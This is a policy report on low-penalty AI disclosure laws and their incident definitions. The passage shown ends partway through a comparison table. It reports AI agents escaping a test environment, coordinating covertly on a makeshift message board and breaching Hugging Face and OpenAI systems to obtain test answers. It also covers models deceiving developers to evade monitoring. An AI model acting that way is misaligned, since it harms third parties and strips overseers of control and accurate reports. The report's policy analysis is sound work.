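# Designing low-penalty disclosure laws to produce usable evidence about AI risk

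## What low-penalty disclosure laws are and which AI laws are of this kind

A low-penalty disclosure law requires companies to report or publish information about their activities, does not require approval beforehand, and punishes violations with fines that are small relative to the companies' revenues. Three American states have written such laws for the developers of the most powerful AI models: California in 2025, New York in 2025 (rewritten in 2026), and Illinois in 2026. All three require the largest developers to publish how they manage the risk of catastrophe and to notify a state office when certain dangerous events occur. Lawmakers hoped this information would protect the public directly and help later legislatures decide what further rules AI needs.

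The second hope depends on usable evidence, meaning reported data good enough for answering a stated policy question, such as whether a particular kind of failure is becoming more frequent. Companies can obey a disclosure law without producing such evidence. Reporting systems for drug safety, cyber breaches, emissions and vehicle crashes are all older than the AI laws, so drafters can use the record of those systems for comparison.

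### Disclosure compared with licensing, standards and liability

Licensing requires a company to get a regulator's approval before selling a product, as American drug companies must for a new medicine by submitting trial data to the Food and Drug Administration. Mandatory safety standards set requirements that a product must meet, as federal crash standards do for cars, but the maker doesn't need permission before selling it. Under liability law, a company decides how careful to be, and a court can make it pay if somebody gets hurt. A disclosure law also leaves that decision to the company but requires it to tell others what it decided.

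The law firm Akerman loosely compares the Illinois law to federal securities regulation because developers describe how they handle the risks, and the public and others draw their own conclusions. On its face, the law does not empower the state to call a model good or bad.

Low-penalty disclosure laws give companies less reason to disclose than licensing does. A drug company can't get a licence if it withholds its trial data, whereas an AI developer that withholds an incident report risks only a modest fine, and only if somebody finds out. Whoever drafts a disclosure law therefore has to add separately the incentives and checks that come with licensing almost automatically.

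The state AI laws require more than disclosure. In California and New York, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to comply with its own published safety framework, so each company in effect writes its own standard, which the attorney general can enforce. The statutes list the topics a framework must cover but let the company choose the level of protection.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a covered model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence, but the codified New York section, New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), contains no safety test that a developer could fail. The statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contact persons. A developer that does not file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for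 a full year, plus an amount equal to its unpaid share of the office's costs. Registration has some value as evidence because the office must publish the list of filers, which lets outsiders see which large companies owe reports.

### Incident reports and standing disclosures

One of the two products of these laws is the incident report, which describes a single event. California's law requires the state's reporting channel to collect the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a reportable "critical safety incident", a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model (*California SB 53*, 2025, AGORA's archive copy of the statute). The term "critical safety incident" mostly covers events in which somebody has already died or been injured, along with some cases of a model deceiving its developer.

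Standing disclosures describe how a company manages risk, whether or not anything has gone wrong. They take three forms:

- A safety framework, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework", sets out how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it secures the model against theft, and how it uses outside assessors. The company must review it at least once a year, and must publish any material change within 30 days with a justification.
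- A transparency report accompanies each new or substantially modified model. Every covered developer gives basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. Large developers add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.
- A summary of risk from internal use covers models that the company runs for its own purposes, including any that it has not released. Large developers send it to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

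Companies publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their websites, with any redactions needed to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. Incident reports and internal-use summaries go to a state office in confidence, and all three states exempt them from public-records requests. The legislature is guaranteed only an annual report on the incidents, in anonymised and aggregated form. California's first annual report is due from 1 January 2027, New York's from 1 January 2028 and Illinois's by 1 January 2029, so none was due as of December 2026.

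A series of incident reports might show whether some failure is becoming more common, provided that companies notice and report a steady share of the cases. Frameworks and transparency reports can show what companies claim to test and how their practices differ, but frameworks don't record events that can be counted. Drafters who want evidence of trends therefore have to rely on incident reports, which, unlike the other documents, outsiders cannot inspect in any of the three states.

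### Why legislators chose disclosure

California first considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols before training, to keep the ability to shut a model down, and to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting among other things that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading. He then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025.

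The working group's approach is known as "trust but verify". Developers know far more about their models than any government does, and the technology was changing too quickly for a legislature to set detailed standards with much confidence. The report therefore proposed relying on the industry's expertise while requiring enough openness, outside assessment and reporting of adverse events for others to check what the companies say.

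Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and put part of this into effect. The legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that reporting across the industry was not consistent or sufficient. It also expected that it might need to legislate again if models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, came to pose catastrophic risks. New York also allowed for later revision by requiring its oversight office to include any recommended changes to the law in its annual report. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, likewise called the laws "the starting point, not the finish line for legislation."

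That reasoning explains the choice of disclosure, but the size of the fines came out of bargaining. The legislature's bill analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists what the sponsors gave up "to address opposition concerns". They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030. They also raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, and moved internal-use assessments out of public view.

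New York also scaled back its law. The RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act), as the legislature passed it in June 2025, allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The limits are now $1 million and $3 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Amendments then brought it into line with California's law.

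These concessions limit the evidence the law can produce. Audits would have tested whether the disclosures were true, and a wider definition of incident would have produced more reports to analyse. In SB 53's findings, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but according to the committee's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. Each developer must explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risk, and can do so in its own terms.

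### The three state laws

All three laws cover the same companies. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish the basic transparency report. Only large frontier developers must produce the safety framework, the risk summaries and the internal-use reports. The laws also define catastrophic risk in the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack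 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
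| Main additions to the shared duties | None | Registration every two years; the office can add reporting duties | Annual registration; yearly independent audit; machine-readable risk summaries |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Fine as a share of $500 million revenue | 0.2% | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 0.2%, then 0.6% |

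New York's law (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) copies most of California's wording and differs mainly in who runs it. The office in charge, part of the Department of Financial Services, can make rules that add reporting requirements, including for information gathered after an incident. California's sponsors removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and a state department now only recommends changes to the legislature. New York's office can therefore do more than its California counterpart if the first reports are uninformative, but it will need staff to do so. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire*, 2026). It opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced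 an enforcement unit that was still hiring (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

Illinois went furthest in checking compliance. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure duties. The company then publishes a redacted version of the report. New York's legislature had passed a similar duty, but it was removed during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois also kept its fines low. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort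 to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same maximum fines as New York's and notes that only the Illinois attorney general can enforce them.

The table assumes the smallest company that counts as large, so the fines are a smaller share of revenue for companies above that size. For a developer with revenue of $10 billion, $1 million is 0.01%. Alphabet, whose revenue counts toward the threshold because it owns Google, reported about $350 billion for 2024, so it takes in $1 million roughly every 90 seconds and New York's $3 million in about four and a half minutes. The ceilings apply per violation, so a company that broke several duties could owe several fines. In California and New York, the penalty clauses for failing to report an incident cover only large frontier developers. A start-up with less than $500 million of revenue that trains a model above the computing threshold must still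 report incidents, but it faces no fine under those clauses if it does not.

How much the remaining differences matter is debatable. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, judged them minor but meaningful and put more weight on the convergence. The convergence makes the evidence a good deal more useful, because three states that define an incident in nearly identical words could in principle pool their incident counts. But any flaw in the shared definition also affects all three states.

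### The European Union's heavier fines

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a much heavier law that includes similar reporting duties. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations. As Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes, the three states' threshold is ten times higher, so the European duties cover more models.

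Article 101 of the Act lets the Commission fine a provider of such models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the maximum rises with turnover, it remains significant for even the largest companies. For Alphabet, 3% of 2024 revenue is about $10.5 billion, and California's attorney general would have to prove some 10,500 separate violations to reach that sum. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Because of both powers, the AI Act is not a low-penalty disclosure law, but it is a useful comparison. If European incident reports turn out fuller than American ones, the difference in penalties could be one reason, though the definitions and regulators also differ.

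### The federal position in the United States

No federal statute requires AI developers in general to report dangerous incidents. In their September 2026 Reuters survey of existing rules, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found only partial substitutes. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its product. If a developer sees alarming behaviour in its own tests but no breach, investor loss or consumer harm follows, it may have no clear duty to tell the public.

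In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Federal guidance now has a term for such events, "control incidents", but the guidance is voluntary. The White House has also pressed developers for disclosure, but no general statute backs the demand.

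For much of this period, the federal government focused on preempting, or overriding, the state laws. An executive order of December 2025 promised a federal standard that would do so, and a White House framework of March 2026 outlined policies that the administration considers "minimally burdensome" (Hayden, *New IFS Report on State AI Laws*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a change in mood to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. By June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had circulated a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, and that month OpenAI published a blueprint proposing "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the recent state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Bullock considers the draft act the best federal framework yet proposed for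 frontier AI safety, but judges it harmful on balance as written because it would override so many state laws.

California, New York and Illinois each let a developer follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own, once the state has designated the federal rule as equivalent. New York requires a developer that does this to send the state a copy of every incident report at the same time as it reports to federal authorities. Illinois will designate a federal rule only if that rule also requires independent audits. California's statute has neither condition, so the state could designate a federal rule under which it receives no incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services would still have to send the legislature an annual report on critical safety incidents, but might lack the incident reports it needs to write one.

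## Deciding what the reports must be able to show

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench ineffective policies, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious risks. The hope that disclosure will inform later laws is a response to this dilemma. A drafter also has to choose which questions the evidence should answer, since each kind of question needs different data.

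Researchers have not agreed on those questions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the purpose of incident reports among the unsolved problems and attributes differences between existing report templates to disagreement about that purpose. For example, the European Commission's template focuses on identifying the product involved, while the OECD's has more questions about how people were using the system.

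### Four uses of reports

**Raising an alarm** takes one report that arrives while somebody can still act. The report has to describe what is happening, whether it is continuing and whom to call, but the reporter can explain the cause later. If an AI agent has escaped a developer's test environment and entered another company's servers, that company gains more from a phone call within hours than from a full account a month later.

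**Learning causes** requires detailed narratives and logs. For an incident involving an AI agent, an investigator needs a record of the agent's actions, its instructions, the tools it could use and any recent change to its permissions. Records of who approved the system's design and safeguards can show whether management decisions contributed. The four basic items that California's reporting channel must collect are enough to raise an alarm but not to establish a cause. Companies also have to keep the logs before anyone asks for them, so a law meant to reveal causes may need to require companies to retain records.

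**Measuring rates and trends** requires a count of all events of a given kind, or of a steady share of them, and a measure of how much people used the system (exposure). A hundred brief, consistent records are more useful for this than one excellent investigation.

**Testing company claims** requires disclosures that readers can compare. If two developers each say that they test rigorously for cyberattack abilities, a reader can't rank those statements, but could rank scores from the same test under the same conditions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) draws on an index that scored 14 developers in 2024 against a common list of questions. The developers averaged 31% for openness about risk mitigations and 15% for openness about their models' effects once in use, which was the lowest average for any area. The index measures how much companies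 disclose, not whether the disclosures are true.

The state AI laws can serve some of these uses much better than others. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) points out that the California and New York laws cover only a handful of developers and a narrow set of serious events. Reports under such laws can still raise an alarm and, if they are detailed enough, show what caused an event, because a single event is enough for both uses. They can also be used to test claims if the law makes companies answer the same questions.

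Reports triggered only by rare, serious events can't be used to measure trends with any confidence. If the underlying danger never changed and produced an average of three independent reports a year, chance alone would bring six or more reports in about one year in twelve, and one or none in about one year in five. A legislature that saw reports double from three to six would therefore learn very little about whether the danger had grown. A year with no reports would be compatible with an underlying average of up to about three. With an average of 300 reports, chance would seldom move the annual total by more than about 12%. Drafters who want to measure trends therefore need a trigger that also captures more common, less serious events.

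### Why a count of reports is not a measure of danger

Even plentiful reports can mislead. The number that reaches an authority is the product of four quantities:

reports = exposure × true incident rate × detection probability × reporting probability

The true incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of use. Detection probability is the chance that the company notices an incident, and reporting probability is the chance that it reports one it has noticed. The formula assumes the office has removed duplicates and mistaken reports.

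Two hypothetical developers have AI agents that do similar work. The unit of exposure is the agent-hour, which is one hour of work by one agent.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (agent-hours) | 40 million | 10 million |
| True incidents per million hours | 2 | 6 |
| Incidents | 80 | 60 |
| Share noticed | 50% | 50% |
| Share of noticed incidents reported | 80% | 20% |
| Reports | 32 | 6 |
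| Reports per million hours | 0.8 | 0.6 |

B's true incident rate is three times A's, but A looks more than five times as dangerous on the raw count. Dividing by exposure narrows the gap, yet A still looks worse. To get the right answer, the office would also have to divide by the share of incidents reported to it, which is 40% for A and 10% for B. It doesn't know either share, though drug safety researchers have developed methods for estimating how many incidents go unreported. If B began reporting 40% of its incidents, as A does, its reports would rise from 6 to 24 with no change in safety.

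Trends within one company are easier to interpret than comparisons between companies. If the detection and reporting probabilities stay the same between years, they cancel out, and a 50% rise in reports per hour means a 50% rise in the true rate. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute levels for this reason. But these probabilities are least likely to stay the same in a law's first years, when companies are working out what to report and changing their monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. A developer that improved its automated monitoring to catch such incidents would file more reports and might appear to have become more dangerous.

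Accounting for exposure can also reverse a conclusion. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the number of conversations about suicide or self-harm in which chatbots encouraged American users to self-harm, or failed to discourage them, rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But all conversations in which users sought support on the subject tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. These figures come from applying OpenAI's published data to every chatbot. When the researchers allowed for such uncertainty, their model gave a weight of only 59% to the conclusion that exposure had risen while harm per conversation had fallen.

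The same case shows how much totals depend on what counts as one incident. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, recorded cases of the matching harm rose from two in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025, mainly because two of the 2025 entries each summarised a large number of cases. A single flaw in a widely used model can also recur in thousands of places, and Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open question whether that is one incident or many. A drafter has to decide this in advance and choose a matching unit of exposure. Agent-hours work for misbehaving agents and conversations for chatbots, but neither unit is much use for model theft.

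### Whether anyone uses what companies disclose

Good data can still go unread. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examines eight American disclosure policies to find out why some work. It describes a cycle in which a company discloses information, readers change their behaviour, and the company notices and changes its own. People use information when it becomes "embedded" in decisions they already make. This depends on whether the information helps them reach a goal, fits their routine and makes sense to them.

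Restaurants in Los Angeles County must post a hygiene grade in the window, where customers see it while deciding where to eat. The letter grades are easy to understand because they are familiar from school. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. Employers planning a mass layoff must give 60 days' notice. The notice is simple and highly relevant to workers, but it generally comes too late for them to change the decision. Of the eight policies, only restaurant grades and corporate financial reporting became highly embedded in the decisions of both readers and companies.

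In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) review studies of loan terms, medical consent forms, contract terms and other disclosures. They conclude that mandated disclosure chronically fails to achieve its purpose and that its costs usually exceed its benefits. They argue that this failure is inherent because disclosure assumes that people want to study complex choices and can do so, and because it succeeds only if lawmakers, companies and readers each complete a long series of tasks, which is unlikely. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good."

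Their target, however, is a standard disclosure given to an unsophisticated person facing an unfamiliar choice, such as a borrower or a patient. A regulator reads reports for a living, can hire specialists and may be able to ask follow-up questions. Mortgage disclosure suggests that these differences matter. American banks must publish data on whom they lend to, and Fung, Graham and Weil found that few loan applicants look at it, but community groups and bank regulators do. Banks become highly sensitive to their lending record when they seek to merge, because they must then satisfy community lending requirements. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite another encouraging result from a study of laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average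 of 10.1%, possibly because the duty to report deterred careless practices.

Even with a better reader, lawmakers still have to define the duty clearly, and companies still have to gather the facts and resist the temptation to say little. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) explains why state laws on disclosing medical errors had failed by then. One reason was that consumers, in this case patients, rarely consulted the data. But telling an error from an unavoidable complication could also require an investigation, and errors usually had few witnesses, so that sometimes even the doctors were unaware of them. These last two difficulties would hamper a regulator just as much, and both seem likely to arise with failures inside an AI company.

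Regulators can also receive more reports than they can review. Bommasani and colleagues warn that overly broad criteria have overwhelmed reporting systems elsewhere, and they cite an estimate that the federal cybersecurity agency will need billions of dollars over ten years to administer and review mandatory reports of cyber incidents. They advise starting with a tightly defined set of harms and revising it as reports come in. A narrow start suits raising alarms and learning about causes, but it postpones any measurement of trends.

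The idea of embedded information applies to officials too. Bank regulators could use the lending data in merger reviews, but California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable recurring decision under SB 53. The legislature can change the law, but it is guaranteed only anonymised totals, so details about causes may never reach it. A drafter could reduce this risk by writing a specific decision into the statute, such as a yearly review of the trigger, and listing the data that the review must consider.

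Ben-Shahar and Schneider also contend that disclosure drives out better regulation. The evidence from the AI laws is mixed. SB 53 came after a stricter bill was vetoed, so it did not displace a law that was about to take effect, and Illinois later added audits to the same duties. *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, a reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, argues that the test of a disclosure's success should depend on its aim. A law meant to inform policy should be judged less by how many citizens read the reports than by whether the responsible office can answer the legislature's questions.

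### Seven design choices and nine industries

Wei and Heim identified seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ, which provide a checklist for designing a reporting system to fit its purpose. The right-hand column below applies these dimensions to California's law.

| Dimension | Options | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning; accountability for harm | Elements of both |
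| Who reports and who receives | Companies, employees, users, victims, third parties, governments | Developers and the public report to a state emergency office |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Safety and security |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm | Mostly harm, plus some deception by models |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, mandatory | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for the public |
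| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential, anonymous | Confidential for developers |
| Action after a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Annual anonymised summary |

In this scheme, a hazard is a dangerous condition in the system itself, and a situation arises when the system is in an environment where that hazard could do damage.

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals favour opposite designs. People share mistakes more freely when they won't be punished, but accountability requires identifying who was responsible. Wei and Heim suggest that a government wanting both may need separate systems. Under SB 53, developers report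 to one office through a single system and can be fined for failing to report, so the law may produce fewer candid accounts of causes than a system built only for learning.

The industries also differ in who holds the information. Harm from pesticides can appear far from the manufacturer, so American reporting draws on farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and several agencies. Harm from general-purpose AI may be just as scattered, and if so, reports from developers alone would miss much of it. But data from many channels can be hard to combine, as it is in cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of them duplicates.

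Only a small share of the events an industry can learn from are severe. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Mandatory reporting systems generally focus on severe cases, while voluntary ones collect more of the rest. The best-known voluntary system, in aviation, has received over two million reports since the 1970s. NASA, which runs the system because it does not regulate airlines, removes the reporters' identities.

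Copying a successful design does not guarantee the same result. The federal rail regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. The nine cases are also a favourable sample, since the researchers chose industries with robust reporting regimes. A drafter can learn from them which designs have lasted, but not how often similar designs failed elsewhere.

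## Defining which events must be reported

A disclosure law's trigger is its definition of the events that must be reported. The three American states set their triggers at events close to catastrophe. The first big test came in July 2026, within seven months of California's SB 53 taking effect, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's servers. California officials said the law did not require a report.

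### The states' four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53, which AGORA reproduces in full, recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Somebody gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
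3. People lose control of a frontier model, and somebody dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, and does so in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

The first clause leaves out most thefts because it requires a company to report a theft only if it also learns of an injury. A thief may not use the model to hurt anyone until months later, and the developer may never learn that the stolen model was involved. According to the San Francisco Public Press, lawmakers chose this result when they weakened a provision on reporting hacks during the bill's passage.

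The second clause, read naturally, requires a report only after a disaster large enough to meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and the state would probably already know about a disaster that large. A looser reading would cover any harm that results from such a risk, but companies have little reason to adopt it. The third clause covers a loss of control that injures even one person, but the statute does not define loss of control.

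Only the fourth clause can produce a warning before anyone gets hurt, so, as Sidhu and colleagues observe, it determines whether a developer must report an event that has not yet hurt anyone. The clause leaves the developer to decide whether the model was deceptive and whether the deception materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The exception for evaluations is reasonable, since developers provoke deception in tests and would otherwise have to report every successful test. But it also excludes much of what developers know about when their models deceive.

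New York and Illinois share this definition almost word for word, although an earlier version of New York's law tied incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The laws may still differ in how certain a company must be before it has to report. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that California required a report only when an incident had definitely taken place, while the New York version signed that December also required one when a developer reasonably believed an incident had occurred. A reasonable-belief standard is better for evidence, because a company that must be certain can delay reporting by investigating slowly.

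### The European and OECD definitions

The EU AI Act sets a much lower bar for severity. A serious incident is one in which an AI system's malfunction, or another incident involving it, leads directly or indirectly to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
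- serious harm to property or the environment

One death or one badly damaged building is enough to meet the definition. But the harm must already have happened, so the definition excludes near misses, as Sidhu and colleagues point out.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wrote its definition as a shared reference for governments and others, so it creates no legal duty. The definition lists similar harms but mostly drops the word "serious". It adds harm to communities and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights, and covers the development of AI systems as well as their use. This breadth suits a public database, but if a law used the definition to trigger mandatory reports to a small state office, the office could receive reports of every copyright dispute over training data.

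The AI Incident Database also accepts alleged "near harm" events. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents in their working definition, but they found no consensus on the term as of July 2025.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. The first warning signs came weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises the company's technical report. Around late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

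In July, agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's later allegation that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also accessed five customer datasets, though Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models or data.

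The agents also entered the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and an account at another service that OpenAI did not name. On 19 July agents broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure.

The public learned of the attack from the victim. According to The Record, Hugging Face published a security disclosure on 16 July, saying it had told law enforcement, and OpenAI published its own account the following Tuesday. OpenAI says it discovered its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models.

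California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. In November the attorney general sued OpenAI over the breach under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

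SB 53's wording explains most of the officials' answer. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, which rules out the first and third clauses, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The fourth clause is less clear. Agents that coordinate on an unapproved message board may be evading their developer's controls, but they are not necessarily deceiving anybody. The exception for evaluations may not apply, because the test was meant to elicit hacking, not deception. A regulator could therefore argue that the clause covered the event, and a developer could dispute that in good faith.

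OpenAI's notice to the European authorities also does not show that the event met the legal definition, because a company that faces the Act's heavier fines may well notify them when it is unsure. The event might qualify as serious harm to property, or as a breach of rights over personal data if the customer datasets contained any.

### What Wiener and OpenAI asked for

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Senator Wiener responded by saying Governor Newsom should have accepted the original, broader bill, SB 1047. Accepting it would have done far more than change which events must be reported, because SB 1047 was much more than a disclosure bill.

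OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI's proposed wording would require developers to monitor for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The proposal would cover the attack on Hugging Face, and the word "could" might bring in attempts that failed. But it would leave out the break-in at OpenAI, since no third party was involved. It would also leave out a case where an agent deleted a hospital's records without reading them, because the wording covers only breaches of confidentiality.

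If California extended SB 53 to models under test, it would also need to change the kinds of event the law covers. The law already allows for incidents inside a company, since its reporting form must include a question about whether the event involved internal use. The breach fell outside the law mainly because three of its four clauses require injury or disaster. OpenAI's wording would fix this for one kind of attack by adding a category that does not depend on harm.

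Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported an expert's criticism of the request: new duties could protect OpenAI's lead by burdening its competitors. OpenAI says its stronger safeguards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". This objection applies mainly to the proposal's monitoring and security duties. A duty to report what a company already knows would cost much less but would also reveal less.

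### The federal definitions

In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. Its definition of an incident does not require an injury or an outside victim. The document uses "super intelligence" (SI) to mean advanced AI systems.

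A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set. Those limits can be explicit or implicit, and are meant either to define the task or to keep humans in charge. The incident can happen during development, evaluation or use. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one.

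An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an agent obeys a command that an attacker hid in a web page, the guidance treats the agent as instructed, so the attack does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. The same applies to a model that somebody deliberately built with a hidden backdoor.

The exclusion follows from how the agencies distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents. They identify a control incident by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system or its information. An event can be both, as happened at Hugging Face. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery without permission may cause a control incident without causing a cybersecurity incident.

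Separating incidents caused by attackers from those in which an agent exceeds its limits on its own also improves the evidence. A combined count could rise because attackers had become more active, even while agents had become better at staying within their limits. However, a developer may need weeks to learn whether an attacker planted an instruction, and the damage can be just as great if one did. A statute could require developers to report both kinds of incident and record the suspected cause separately, so that analysts could sort the cases later.

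The table applies each definition to the breach and to the events of May and June that came before it.

| Definition | Must harm have occurred? | The July breach | The May and June warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Yes, for three of the four kinds | Not reportable, according to California officials | Probably not covered |
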